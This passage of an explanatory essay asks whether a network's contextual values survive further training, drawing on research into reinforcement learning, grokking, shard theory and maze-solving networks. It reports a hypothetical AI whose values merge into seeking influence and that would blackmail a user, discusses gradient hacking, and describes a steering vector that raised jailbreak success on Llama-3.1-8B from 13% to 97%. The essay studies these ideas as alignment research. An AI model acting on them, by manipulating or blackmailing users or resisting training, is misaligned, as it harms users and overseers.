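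The shared neurons therefore seem to carry conflicting aims, but the evidence is clear only for decisions about whether to refuse. Whether this holds in larger models is unknown. A reward model only scores answers, so these results are evidence of conflicting preferences but offer little evidence of how an agent would act on them.

### Can shared neurons keep values apart?

Two values that use the same neurons may or may not interfere with each other. Suppose two neurons respond to context A with activity (1, 1) and to context B with activity (1, −1). Both neurons respond equally strongly in both contexts, and disabling either one would damage the responses to both A and B. The sum of the two activities is 2 in A and 0 in B, so anything that reads the sum responds only to A. Their difference is 0 in A and 2 in B, so anything that reads the difference responds only to B. Each context has its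 own *subspace*, a direction or set of directions in the space of possible activity.

This arrangement also protects the contexts from each other during training. Let the output be $u_1h_1 + u_2h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the two activities. A gradient step for context A changes $u_1$ and $u_2$ by the same amount $c$. In context B the output then changes by $c - c = 0$, although both weights are shared. For a whole layer with weights $W$, the product in the interference formula becomes

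$$\nabla_W L_A\cdot\nabla_W L_B = (\delta_A\cdot\delta_B)(h_A\cdot h_B),$$

where $h$ is the activity coming into the layer and $\delta$ is the slope of the loss for the layer's output. If the incoming activity in the two contexts is at right angles, the product is zero and the layer can learn in one context without disturbing the other. The protection holds for one layer at a time, since training can also change earlier layers and tilt the activity patterns towards each other.

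Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such subspaces in small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, such as responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. They searched for parts of the network's activity whose removal would impair one task and spare another, and scored how cleanly this separated the two tasks. In networks with a type of artificial neuron called tanh, removing individual neurons produced no separation, a score of 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 when they could remove any two subspaces at right angles, and to 0.47 when the subspaces could meet at other angles.

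In language models, Saha and colleagues found largely separate subspaces for grammar and meaning, mainly by checking whether each subspace placed sentences with the same grammar or the same meaning close together. None of this shows that values separate as well. The two cognitive tasks have no computation in common, whereas helpfulness and harmlessness both require judging the same request. Subspaces that are not at right angles can also interfere with each other.

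The best evidence so far on values comes from comparing two ways a model can express the same value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model uses the same internal mechanisms when it favours a value such as tradition by default as when a prompt tells it to. They studied ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, using 26,334 questions that people had put to chatbots. For each value, they averaged the model's internal activity over answers that expressed it and subtracted the average over answers that did not, which gave a direction in activity space. They did this with and without a prompt asking for the value, to get a "prompted" and an "intrinsic" direction.

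The two directions partly overlapped. Adding either one to the model's activity made the model express the value more strongly. On a six-point questionnaire in five languages, the intrinsic direction raised the average score by 1.74 and the prompted direction by 2.21. Han and colleagues then removed from each direction the part it shared with the other. The rest of the intrinsic direction raised the score by only 0.47, while the rest of the prompted direction still raised it by 1.62.

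Much of this extra effect seems to come from a general tendency to follow instructions. The difference between the prompted and intrinsic directions was similar for all ten values. When Han and colleagues added the average difference to Llama-3.1-8B's activity, along with prompts urging it to comply with harmful requests, the share of successful attacks on one test rose from 13% to 97%.

This gives some support to both sides of the debate. A single mechanism for compliance serves many values, so training that changed it could affect all of them at once, as the case for unification would predict. But a value can also affect behaviour in more than one way, so post-training that weakens a model's default preference for tradition might not change its readiness to favour tradition on request. Han and colleagues did no further training, so they tested neither possibility.

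### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

Contextual values might also survive if further training left most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. Supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In one reinforcement learning run, 72% of the weights seemed never to change, 20% changed consistently, and 8% received updates that cancelled out.

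Leaving most weights unchanged does not necessarily protect what they store. The changed weights were spread through nearly all parts of the network, and when Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training on those weights alone, they got an almost identical model. Changing a few weights can therefore produce the whole change in behaviour. In the toy model, changing $w$ is enough to affect every context.

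Later work also suggests that most of the weights that seem unchanged have changed by amounts too small to show in their stored values. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but about 99% keep the same 16-bit value. A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical step in their experiments is about 0.000003, so the weight would need some 26 steps in the same direction before its 16-bit value changed. Training keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise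 reports that an update can change nearly every weight in the precise copy while changing very few of the 16-bit values.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, counted the changed weights again with a stricter test. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two stored values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which hides real changes in very small weights. Under the stricter test, between 36% and 92% of weights kept their stored value after reinforcement learning. The lowest figures came from a model trained for more than 3,000 steps on mixed data. Most of the apparent stability disappeared when Zhu and colleagues made each training update larger, and they cite work in which the same happened when the weights were stored more precisely.

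So reinforcement learning does not seem to protect a large set of weights where old values could persist unchanged. Rounding keeps small updates from affecting the model's behaviour for a time, but repeated updates in the same direction eventually add up enough to change it. Training on different data also tends to change many of the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

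Where training changes a model's weights may matter more than how many it changes. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning mostly avoids the directions that account for most of the size of each weight matrix, while supervised fine-tuning changes them. Reinforcement learning might therefore disturb earlier behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does, even if it changes nearly every weight. They measured weights and accuracy on tasks such as mathematics, so we don't yet know whether the same holds for a model's learned values.

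## Why might further training wear away internal coalitions?

Further training can affect almost everything a language model has learned, since nearly every weight receives a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning. Defenders of unification must also explain why that training would break up a coalition of contextual values and leave something broader in its place. They point to how gradient descent treats harmful parts of a network, and to a preference for simple solutions over long lists of special cases.

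### Harmful parts have no protection

A genetic algorithm mutates copies of a network and keeps the ones that score best. Suppose it produces a copy with two changes, one that lowers the loss by 3 and one that raises it by 1. The copy still scores better than the others, so the algorithm keeps the harmful change along with the useful one. Gradient descent calculates a separate slope for each weight, so it would strengthen the first change and weaken the second in the same step.

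This contrast is central to Beren Millidge's Conjecture essay on gradient hacking, described earlier. Millidge argues that gradient descent leaves no room for one part of a network to do harm while another compensates.

A part of a model can't protect itself by making the loss rise sharply if its weights change by more than a little. The gradient measures only the slope of the loss at the current weights, and a sharp rise nearby doesn't affect that slope. Gradient descent would change the part anyway, raise the loss, and then reduce the damage over later steps.

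Two modules that depend on each other show the difference in numbers. Suppose identical modules produce the outputs $a$ and $b$, and the network combines them as

$$y = \frac{a+b}{2} + 1000\,(a-b)^2.$$

The second term is zero when the modules agree and dominates the output when they don't. Suppose both modules' outputs start at 1, the right answer is 0, and the loss is $y^2$, which starts at 1. A mutation that improves one module alone, from 1 to 0.9, raises the loss to about 120. If a mutation changes both modules by independent random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1, their outputs usually end up too far apart, and only about one mutation in 50 lowers the loss.

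For gradient descent, the slope of $(a-b)^2$ is zero wherever $a$ and $b$ are equal, so both modules get the same gradient. One step with $\eta = 0.1$ takes both to 0.9 and the loss to 0.81, and the modules stay equal at every later step. The dependence that made the pair hard to mutate gives it no protection here. (The modules do have to match almost exactly. If they differed by even 0.001, a step of this size would throw them far apart, and only steps hundreds of times smaller would be safe.)

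If two contextual values relied on each other in this way, training could weaken both at once, but only if they raised the loss on the training data. Training strengthens a coalition that lowers the loss, while one that doesn't affect the loss would change mainly through interference.

On the training data, gradient descent can weaken a drive even when that drive rarely changes the model's choice. Suppose a model's dispositions against helping with scams would give refusal a lead of 4 points over compliance, and its general readiness to help cuts that lead to 3. The model then refuses about 95% of the time instead of 98%, and the loss on a refusal rises from 0.018 to 0.049. Every refusal in the training data therefore weakens the readiness to help with requests of this kind.

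### Value systematization

Removing harmful parts could still leave a network with many values, each of which does well in its own context. Unification would then require a pressure to merge values that already work into a single aim. Richard Ngo describes one in *Value systematization* (2023). An agent systematizes its values when it learns to represent them as special cases of a simpler value with a broader scope, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximising welfare.

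A broader value can reverse behaviour that earlier values supported. A person who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it is useful. Ngo says that, in the language of shard theory, negotiation between shards could lead to coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. He therefore doubts that shards are a good reason to think AI risk is very unlikely.

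One of his examples starts with an AI system that values emotional connections with people and also values appearing trustworthy, because training rewarded both. It might systematize these into a broader value, gaining influence over people. Nothing would change in ordinary conversations, since warmth and a good reputation are effective ways to gain influence. But suppose the system learns something embarrassing about a user that it could use as a threat. Both earlier values count against blackmail, which would end the connection and destroy the trust, but the broader value counts in favour of it if the threat would work.

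The coalition that would have prevented the blackmail is gone, even though the new value accounts for everything its members did in training. If the training data contain no opportunities for blackmail, the training loss is the same before and after the change, so something other than a reduction in that loss must cause it.

Ngo suggests that a bias towards simplicity might wear away internal coalitions. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and engineers strengthen this tendency by penalising large weights. Training that rewards a system for describing its intentions before it acts might also favour intentions that are quick to explain. The preservation of existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism, works against this. Gradient descent moves in small steps, which slows any reorganisation, and the early layers of a network can be harder to change than the later ones.

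Pressure toward simplicity might also remove a value that doesn't fit with the others. Ngo imagines an agent that merges all of its values but one, which leaves the last one disproportionately complex and so a good candidate for removal. As an invented example, suppose five values take 10 units each to represent, 50 in total. If four of them merge into one that takes 12, the total falls to 22, and the fifth value's share rises from 20% to 45%. But removing the fifth value would still reduce the total by only 10 units, so a penalty that adds up the complexity of each part, as the usual penalty on weights does, would push no more strongly toward removing it than before the merger.

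The same bias can also make values narrower, which Ngo calls *value concretization*. Suppose a system values acquiring resources and is then trained only in settings where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if money is the simpler concept, the broader value may disappear. Ngo accepts that all of this is very speculative. He also thinks AI systems may systematize their values much less than people do, partly because brains face tighter limits on size and data, so they need simplicity more.

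### Would the simpler value prevail?

Thane Ruthenis, in a reply to *Value systematization*, asked what could make the urge to systematize strong enough to override whole coalitions of existing values. The human examples mostly involve people doing moral philosophy, which has little in common with gradient descent. An agent that cares about three things also has no obvious reason to replace them with a fourth that generates all three. It might use the fourth as a shortcut when planning, but it would keep checking the shortcut against the original three.

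Ruthenis thinks most apparent systematization consists of such shortcuts. An agent that loves Alice and Bob and plans on the scale of whole countries will find it convenient to aim for a healthy economy, but the economy still matters to it only because of Alice and Bob. People can lose track of which aim was the means and drift towards the more abstract one, but an ideal agent would not.

Ngo answers that the original values are often too vague to preserve. Someone with a rule against killing may approve of pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley, condemn pushing a person onto the tracks, and also believe that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. A broader principle would settle such cases, and Ngo expects highly capable minds to correct the parts of their thinking that don't make sense. Ruthenis points out that people with conflicting rules still choose by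 following whichever rule matters more to them at the time.

Leaving a conflict between two values unresolved raises a network's training loss if the data include cases where those values conflict and mark one answer as right. Gradient descent can then lower the loss by finding a general principle, or it can learn an exception for each kind of case and leave the original values largely intact. If the data include no such cases, the network can let the stronger value prevail without raising its loss.

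Ruthenis does accept a milder kind of unification. Suppose a man values money at 5, power at 4 and the thrill of violence at 2, and acting on the third would always lose him the other two. He can stop valuing violence and make exactly the same choices with less effort. But if he later found himself somewhere that violence went unpunished, his behavior would depend on whether he had dropped that value or merely overruled it.

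### Training in many environments

Ruthenis has also argued for a stronger conclusion, that training should push an agent towards becoming a *wrapper-mind*, which puts all its abilities to work for one fixed goal. *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* starts with an agent that has learned many habits, each of which tends to earn reward in its own setting but not in some others. If the training environments are varied enough, the agent will encounter settings where each habit fails, and training will weaken the habit in proportion to how far it distracts the agent from reward. Only explicitly pursuing whatever the reward measures works well in every setting, so training should strengthen that pursuit at the expense of everything else.

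The essay claims only that training pushes toward wearing away internal coalitions. It concedes that habits often work as well as explicit planning and are much faster, and that a calculator needs no goals at all. It also concedes that the process may stop halfway, as Ruthenis thinks it did in humans, and that gradient descent would probably settle on an imperfect stand-in for the reward.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because an agent can respond to failure by learning an exception. Suppose collecting coins raises the score in 990 of 1,000 games and ruins it in the other ten. If those ten games look different, the agent can learn to ignore coins there and keep the habit elsewhere, just as the three-weight model learned to treat homework and scams differently. Ruthenis answers that a sufficiently complex environment would require more exceptions than the agent could store.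 The agent would then need a general way to work out new habits as it went along, and training would direct that process toward the reward.

A critic in the discussion below the essay saw no reason to put such machinery in charge. The agent could use it when it met something unfamiliar and otherwise keep acting on its existing contextual values. The critic also worried that the argument was true by definition, since a defender could say of any agent that kept several values that its training had not been varied enough. And a capable agent with some other aim could earn full reward just by understanding what training rewarded, so the updates would have nothing to correct.

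*Value Formation*, a longer account by Ruthenis, gives gradient descent a smaller part in the change. Training builds a general planner into the agent. It can't point the planner straight at the reward without bypassing the know-how stored in the agent's habits, so at first the habits direct the planner. The planner then studies the habits, works out what each one is for, and merges them into fewer, broader goals, a process Ruthenis calls *value compilation*. For example, a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows might conclude that he really values status. He would then gladly exchange both for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child.

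The outcome depends on the order of events. Someone who lives where spiders are rare, and enjoys pictures of them and facts about them, may decide they like spiders. If they then move to a country full of spiders and discover they can't bear to be near one, they may settle on liking spiders from a distance. If all three reactions had come up equally often from the start, they might have felt roughly neutral about spiders. Some values can also prevent this kind of revision, as when a person refuses on principle to reconsider a moral rule.

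Value compilation happens in the agent's own reasoning. In a language model with fixed weights, the merged goal would therefore disappear when the conversation ended, unless the system kept notes, and the original dispositions would remain. Further training could make the goal permanent by reinforcing answers that came from such reasoning. Ngo also mentions this route. It may be more plausible than gradient descent finding the broader value unaided, because the model would already be acting on that value and training would only have to copy it into the weights.

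### Grokking

Ngo's shortest description of value systematization is "grokking values". *Grokking* is a late shift in a network from memorised cases to a general rule. In a standard example, described earlier, small transformers trained on division modulo 97 first memorised the half of the problems used for training. They learned to solve the unseen problems many thousands of steps later, when their training accuracy could no longer improve.

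Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attributed the shift to the penalty on large weights. They proposed that the network contains two circuits, or groups of weights that work together. One memorises answers and the other uses the rule to compute them. The second circuit takes longer to learn, but it needs less total weight to give equally confident answers. Once the network has learned it, the penalty favours shifting from the first circuit to the second.

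Suppose, for illustration, that each memorised answer costs 2 units of penalty per point of confidence. The rule costs 40 units per point but serves every problem at once. For 5 points of confidence on 100 training problems, memorising costs 1,000 units and the rule costs 200. The gradients favour the rule as well. It receives a push from all 100 problems, so a push of 0.4 units from each is enough to balance its penalty. A memorised answer receives a push only from its own problem and needs 2 units to keep its strength, so it shrinks to nothing. (If the penalty rose with the square of confidence, the cheapest mixture would keep a little of each memorised answer.)

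With only ten training problems, the order reverses. Memorising takes 100 units and the rule still takes 200, and the two are equal at 20 problems. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if it trained further on too few problems. Their experiments confirmed this, and they called it *ungrokking*. Near the point where the two are equal, they also found networks that only partly generalised.

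Ruthenis's argument about varied environments has the same structure. Special cases take up more of the network as the number of contexts grows, while a general aim takes up about the same amount. But ungrokking shows that further training can also favour the special cases if it covers few enough of them. Post-training on a narrow set of conversations might do this to a language model, much as in Ngo's example of the system that comes to value only money.

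Later work showed that grokking doesn't strictly require a penalty on weights. Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, produced it without one by preventing rounding errors that otherwise stop learning once a network becomes very confident. Pressure towards regular patterns can still make grokking happen much sooner, as the compression penalty did in tests by Sheppard and colleagues.

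### How values differ from arithmetic

Division modulo 97 has one correct rule, and every memorised answer agrees with it, so a network that has learned the rule can lose the memorised answers without getting any problem wrong. Contextual values, however, often conflict for good reason. A model is trained to help with homework and to refuse to help with scams, and a rule that ignored the difference would raise the loss. A broader principle, such as doing what is good for people, might cover both. But it would have to reproduce many judgements about particular cases, and might take more weight to represent than the values it replaced. Ngo raises a similar doubt: an agent that pursues a simple value such as total welfare may need more complex strategies, so its network as a whole might not be much simpler.

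In arithmetic, testing the network on the unseen half of the problems also shows whether it has found the right rule. But several broad values may fit a model's training data equally well. For example, caring about people and seeking influence over them would both fit a warm manner. These values would lead to different actions only in situations the data leave out, so consistent preferences alone would not show which of them a large model had learned.

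The training conditions differ too. In grokking experiments, a network keeps training on the same few thousand problems long after it has learned them. A language model sees most of its pretraining text only once or a few times, and its post-training is short by comparison. A large network may also have room to keep special cases alongside a general rule, especially if the penalty on weights is weak. Spare capacity does not always stop a network from finding general patterns, though. Freeborn describes experiments from 2017 in which networks with enough capacity to memorise completely random labels still generalised well when the labels were real.

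Grokking is therefore a better analogy for some coalitions than for others. A model with one disposition against forging medical charts and another against forging safety inspections could plausibly merge them, because both lead to honest behavior and a single disposition would incur a smaller weight penalty. Readiness to help and readiness to refuse lead to opposite actions, so merging them would take a principle that determines when to do which. Until training finds such a principle with a smaller weight penalty than the exceptions, the penalty does not favor removing either disposition.

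## Why might contextual values survive further training?

A penalty on weights can merge two values only if another arrangement of the weights has a lower penalty, and the loss can weaken a value only if that value makes the outputs worse. People who expect contextual values to survive argue that ordinary training often meets neither condition. Much of their argument comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022.

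### From juice to a set of values

*Shard theory is it true for humans* recounts Pope and Turner's main example, a baby who enjoys juice. The taste of sugar triggers an innate reward, which strengthens whatever the baby's brain did just beforehand, such as making it reach for a juice pouch in front of it. At this stage the baby has little more than a reflex. Later it moves around until it finds a pouch, and the reward then strengthens the searching too. Once the baby can picture where a pouch might be, the thought of one behind the sofa is enough to start a search. By then the baby has a learned value, because it steers towards juice by whatever route is available. The value is contextual because it needs a cue, such as the sight or thought of a pouch.

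The baby acquires other values in the same way, perhaps for toys and for the company of adults. In shard theory, each active value "bids" for the kinds of plans that led to reward in the past. The values all influence the same planner and use the same model of the world, so they don't each need their own planner.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the baby's drive for juice has a strength of 4 when a pouch is in view, and its drive for company has a strength of 3 when an adult is smiling at it. The baby reaches for the pouch. If the adult starts to sing and the drive for company rises to 5, the baby turns to the adult, then back to the juice when the singing stops. An observer who assumed that the baby had one goal would find this behaviour erratic.

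Pope and Turner meant this as a theory of people as well as machines. On their view, the genome supplies the rewards and the learning rule, and people learn most of what they care about in general-purpose brain tissue. Human values are therefore not "an incredibly complicated, genetically hard-coded set of drives". This weakens any sharp contrast between brains and networks. If adults keep many values in tissue that the same learning process can revise, shared storage alone doesn't unify a mind's values.

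Critics reply that many human attitudes, including political ones, are partly heritable, which suggests that genes do more than this. But mathematical ability is partly heritable too, and no gene could plausibly encode algebra. Genes might affect both by changing how easily parts of the brain learn or connect. A bigger problem with the comparison is that people's lifelong drives may keep their values varied, whereas a network depends on its developers to keep supplying varied training data.

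### Values that training doesn't activate

A value that stays inactive throughout further training has the simplest protection. Suppose a neuron with activity $h$ affects the output through a weight $v$. The gradient for that weight is

$$\frac{dL}{dv} = \delta h,$$

where $\delta$ is the slope of the loss for whatever $v$ feeds into. If the neuron is silent on every training example, $h$ is zero and so is the gradient, however large the model's errors are. In the toy model of homework and scams, the weight $b$ behaved like this during training on homework alone.

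The protection is weaker if the neuron is slightly active instead of fully inactive. Most language models are trained with a version of Adam, an algorithm that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. A weight can therefore move about as far as its neighbour even if its gradient is a thousand times smaller, as long as that gradient always points the same way. A small gradient reliably protects a weight only if the gradient is exactly zero or keeps changing sign.

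Even a weight with no gradient can shrink. Engineers usually apply the penalty on large weights as *weight decay*, which reduces every weight slightly at each step:

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the decay rate. If $\eta = 3\times10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, each step removes 0.003% of the weight, and only about 5% of it remains after 100,000 steps. If the learning rate fell steadily to zero over that run, about 22% would remain. With $\eta = 10^{-5}$ and the same $\lambda$, 99.9% remains after 1,000 steps. These illustrative settings show why a long training run might erase an unused value that a short round of fine-tuning would barely change.

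A value can lose its influence long before it disappears. In the factory example, two dispositions with a combined strength of 6 outweighed a readiness to comply with a strength of 5. Suppose further training never mentions records or safety but keeps the readiness to comply at 5. If the strength of the other two dispositions shrinks in proportion to their weights, their combined strength would fall below 5 after about 6,000 steps at the higher learning rate, or about 180,000 at the lower one. A disposition that depends on two consecutive layers that training doesn't otherwise change would fade faster, because both layers shrink.

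Shared weights also drift as the model trains on other contexts, which is how training on homework weakened the toy model's refusal of scams. In a deep network, training can also alter the early layers that recognise a cue. The cue might then stop triggering a value even if the weights that store the value are unchanged.

So this protection works best for a value with its own cue and weights, when training is short and doesn't include the cue. Few weights in a language model are likely to be fully protected, since reinforcement learning gives nearly all of them some gradient. But if the gradient is small and inconsistent, a value may still be mostly unchanged after a few hundred steps.

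### Contexts where the loss is already low

A value that training does activate can still escape much change if the model already gives the right answer. Suppose the data contain requests for help with scams, and refusal leads compliance by $m$ points. The model refuses with probability $p = \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the same function as in the reward models' loss. With the usual loss of $-\log p$,

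$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -(1-p).$$

With no lead, the slope has a size of 0.5. With a lead of 4 points, the model refuses 98% of the time and the slope's size falls to 0.018, so the push for change is 28 times weaker.

Because the push is weak, other training can also damage the refusals at first. But if that training reduces the lead from 4 points to 1, the slope grows to 0.27, 15 times its earlier size. As long as the data still include scams, the loss will tend to restore the refusals. Developers can therefore preserve a behaviour by continuing to include a few examples of it, even if those examples have almost no effect while the behaviour is intact.

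Reinforcement learning has a similar property. In one common method for language models, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the update depends on how far each answer's score is above or below the group's average. If the model refuses every time and every refusal gets full marks, every score equals the average. The prompt then produces no update, apart from the effect of any penalty for moving too far from the earlier model.

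In both cases, the loss protects the behaviour but not necessarily the values behind it. If value systematization replaced two separate dispositions against fraud with a general one that produced the same refusals, the loss would not penalize the change. Low loss removes one pressure on a coalition to change, but weight decay and any bias towards simplicity could still change it.

### Behaviour that shapes its own training

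Reinforcement learning works only on the actions a model tries, so the model's existing values affect what it learns next. Similarly, a person who avoids cocaine for fear of addiction never gets the reward that would strengthen a craving for it.

Suppose a model forges a record with probability $p$, and forging would earn a reward of $r_1$ while refusing earns $r_2$. On average, reinforcement learning pushes the model's preference for forging upwards at a rate proportional to

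$$p(1-p)(r_1-r_2).$$

At $p = 0.5$, the first two factors multiply to 0.25. At $p = 0.01$, they multiply to about 0.01, so the model learns to forge 25 times more slowly, although the reward is just as large. If the model forges on average once in 100,000 answers and writes 80,000 answers during training, there is a 45% chance that it never forges and so never receives the reward.

An extreme case is an agent that always takes the action it rates highest. Suppose it expects no reward from either of two corridors, one containing 1 unit of reward and the other 10. It picks the first by chance, finds 1 unit, and now rates that corridor above the other, so it will never try the second. Engineers avoid this by making agents explore, but the example shows how early experience can limit what later training changes.

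*Shard Theory*, David Udell's overview of the theory, adds that shards last longer by steering toward situations that reinforce them further. For example, a person who values company seeks out friends, and pleasant meetings then strengthen that value. This process can maintain several values at once if each leads to its own rewards.

An agent's existing values may survive even after it tries something harmful. In *peligrietzer's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Peli Grietzer considers someone who takes ketamine before studying maths. If it feels good, the reward strengthens the habit a little. But the person also learns what the habit would lead to, and those consequences conflict with their stronger values. One reward creates only a weak value, which can't yet outweigh the established ones. On this account, an agent can explore fairly freely without losing its values or having to reason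 about protecting them. The protection would fail if the first reward were large enough, or if the agent didn't recognise that the consequences conflicted with its established values until the habit was strong.

An agent's thoughts when it receives a reward can also affect which dispositions the reward strengthens. Turner imagines a villain who ties you to a chair and stimulates your brain's reward system to corrupt your values. If you could convince yourself that you had just rescued a puppy, the reward would strengthen your altruism, though Turner doubts that people could do this. The reasoning a language model writes before an answer is part of the output that training reinforces, so the reasons it gives could affect which dispositions grow stronger.

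These protections are weaker for language models than for people, because a person chooses many of their own experiences, while a developer usually chooses the model's prompts. Supervised fine-tuning can present the forged record as the right answer even if the model would never have written it. Developers can also increase exploration or reward small steps towards a behaviour that the model never shows in full. The model has more influence when it acts over many steps, because its early actions help determine which situations it faces later.

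### A maze-solver with two goals

The best-known evidence for shard theory comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The paper examined a small network, with 3.5 million weights, that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five area at the top right, and the network was rewarded only for reaching it. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

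Mini and colleagues collected about 5,200 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner separated. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model given three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time, which removed somewhat more than a third of the errors. This is good evidence that context affects the choice, but it leaves much of the choice unexplained.

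Even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps, the network's choice also depended on the straight-line distance to the cheese from the point where the paths separated. A single-minded agent that disliked long walks might also give up on distant cheese, but it should care about steps rather than straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues took the result as a sign that cheese nearby in the picture triggers the pursuit of cheese. They found mostly similar results in over a dozen networks trained with the cheese in areas of different sizes.

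Mini and colleagues then looked inside the network at a layer with 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. In 11 of the channels, activity was high where the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, they replaced the activity in them with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the point of decision changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

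When Mini and colleagues set just one number out of 32,768, a single point in one cheese channel, to a high value, the network often went to the matching place in the maze instead of to the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the network's usual route to the corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese.

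The researchers could also influence the two goals separately. They recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted the difference from its normal activity. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference, calculated from two mazes with different top-right corners, made it more likely to go to the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects. However, adding the cheese difference didn't make the network go for the cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it avoid the corner.

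The study shows that one reward can produce two goals when the training data don't distinguish them. In the training mazes, heading for the top right was a good way to get close to the cheese, and looking for cheese helped with the last few steps. More training on the same mazes would have done little to remove either goal, because the network already reached the cheese almost every time. Training on mazes with cheese elsewhere would have penalised heading for the corner. Mini and colleagues did no further training, so their results show how contextual goals can form and coexist, but not whether they last.

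*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a later master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes a smaller network playing a related game. The network had to collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to unlock the way to a gem. The same channels responded to all four targets, at different levels of activity, instead of each target having its own channels.

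In a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one target in each arm, the agent still went for the blue key first 93% of the time. When the researchers added 4.8 to every number in one layer, it went for the green key 94% of the time. Such changes can push activity outside its normal range, so the switch may not reflect how the network normally chooses. The researchers got stronger evidence by setting activity to zero in three arms, after which the agent reliably went to the fourth. They also found that strongly negative activity marked the areas the agent still had to visit.

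These shared channels make the first maze study a less reliable guide to how networks store several goals. An update that changed how the network pursues the green key could easily affect how it pursues the others. But the network may have been able to use the same channels for all the keys because they were steps towards one gem, whereas readiness to help and readiness to refuse can call for opposite actions. Most of the findings also come from one snapshot of one small network.

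### How much of shard theory does the case need?

Critics say that shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. If a shard is any calculation that affects behaviour in some situations, a single-minded agent has shards too, since even an agent that cares only about money needs different skills for selling cars and buying shares. The theory would then fit every possible network, so it would predict nothing.

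The maze studies show how hard it is to be more specific. The 11 cheese channels account for only part of the first network's pursuit of cheese, and no set of channels in the second network is specific to one target. Researchers might instead define a shard as a recurring pattern in the weight changes that reinforcement learning makes. They could measure such patterns, but a pattern need not correspond to anything the agent values.

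A behavioural definition of values is enough to study whether they survive further training. A researcher can check whether a disposition appears with certain cues and disappears without them, train the model on something else, and repeat the test. The researcher has to change the cues without changing the facts that matter to the choice, or they will mistake a skill for a value.

The claim that shards bargain is harder to defend. Some accounts of the theory describe shards as negotiating, and use this to explain why people break their resolutions. Yet the same accounts describe a single shard as fairly simple, perhaps no more than a routine that runs when a cue appears. A network can also combine values without bargaining by adding up their influence on a choice, and the results from the first maze network are compatible with that. Neuroscientists describe a similarly simple process in the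 lamprey, a jawless fish. Different parts of its brain signal for different actions, such as fleeing or mating, and another structure lets the strongest signal through.

Shards have a more elaborate role in Turner's account of how values change. He imagines Alice, an atheist who is dating a religious man called Rick and has come to value his happiness. Converting would please Rick, but her other values would oppose it if she considered it openly. So the part of her that wants to please him favours going to church for respectable reasons, such as spending time together. She finds church rewarding and gradually comes to value religion.

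A reader objected that shards share one picture of the world, so if the shard that favours Rick can foresee Alice's conversion, the shard that favours atheism should foresee it too and oppose the plan. Another reader suggested a simpler explanation, that no shard plans the conversion. Each visit to church is rewarding and acceptable to all of Alice's values at the time. Whichever explanation is right, Alice changes in a way she would have refused if someone had proposed it directly. Her values can stop her from choosing a change she foresees, but they protect her less against a series of small ones.

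The argument that contextual values survive further training doesn't depend on bargaining between shards. Whether or not shards exist, an inactive neuron gets no gradient, and an answer that a model never gives gets no reward. Shard theory adds a prediction about what kinds of values training produces, but these protections could hold even if that prediction is wrong.

Many of the theory's proponents also expect unification, because they think values that plan ahead will gain control over simpler ones. A person who values their health may avoid the sweet shop, so the cue for their craving never appears and the craving is no longer rewarded. In a network, such a craving would get no gradient either, and its weights might barely change during a short period of training. The network would behave as if it had lost the value until the cue appeared again.

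## What do experiments show when training continues?

Most experiments on whether a disposition persists through further training use harmful behaviour, because it is easy to recognise and developers want to know whether they have removed it.

### From insecure code to bad advice

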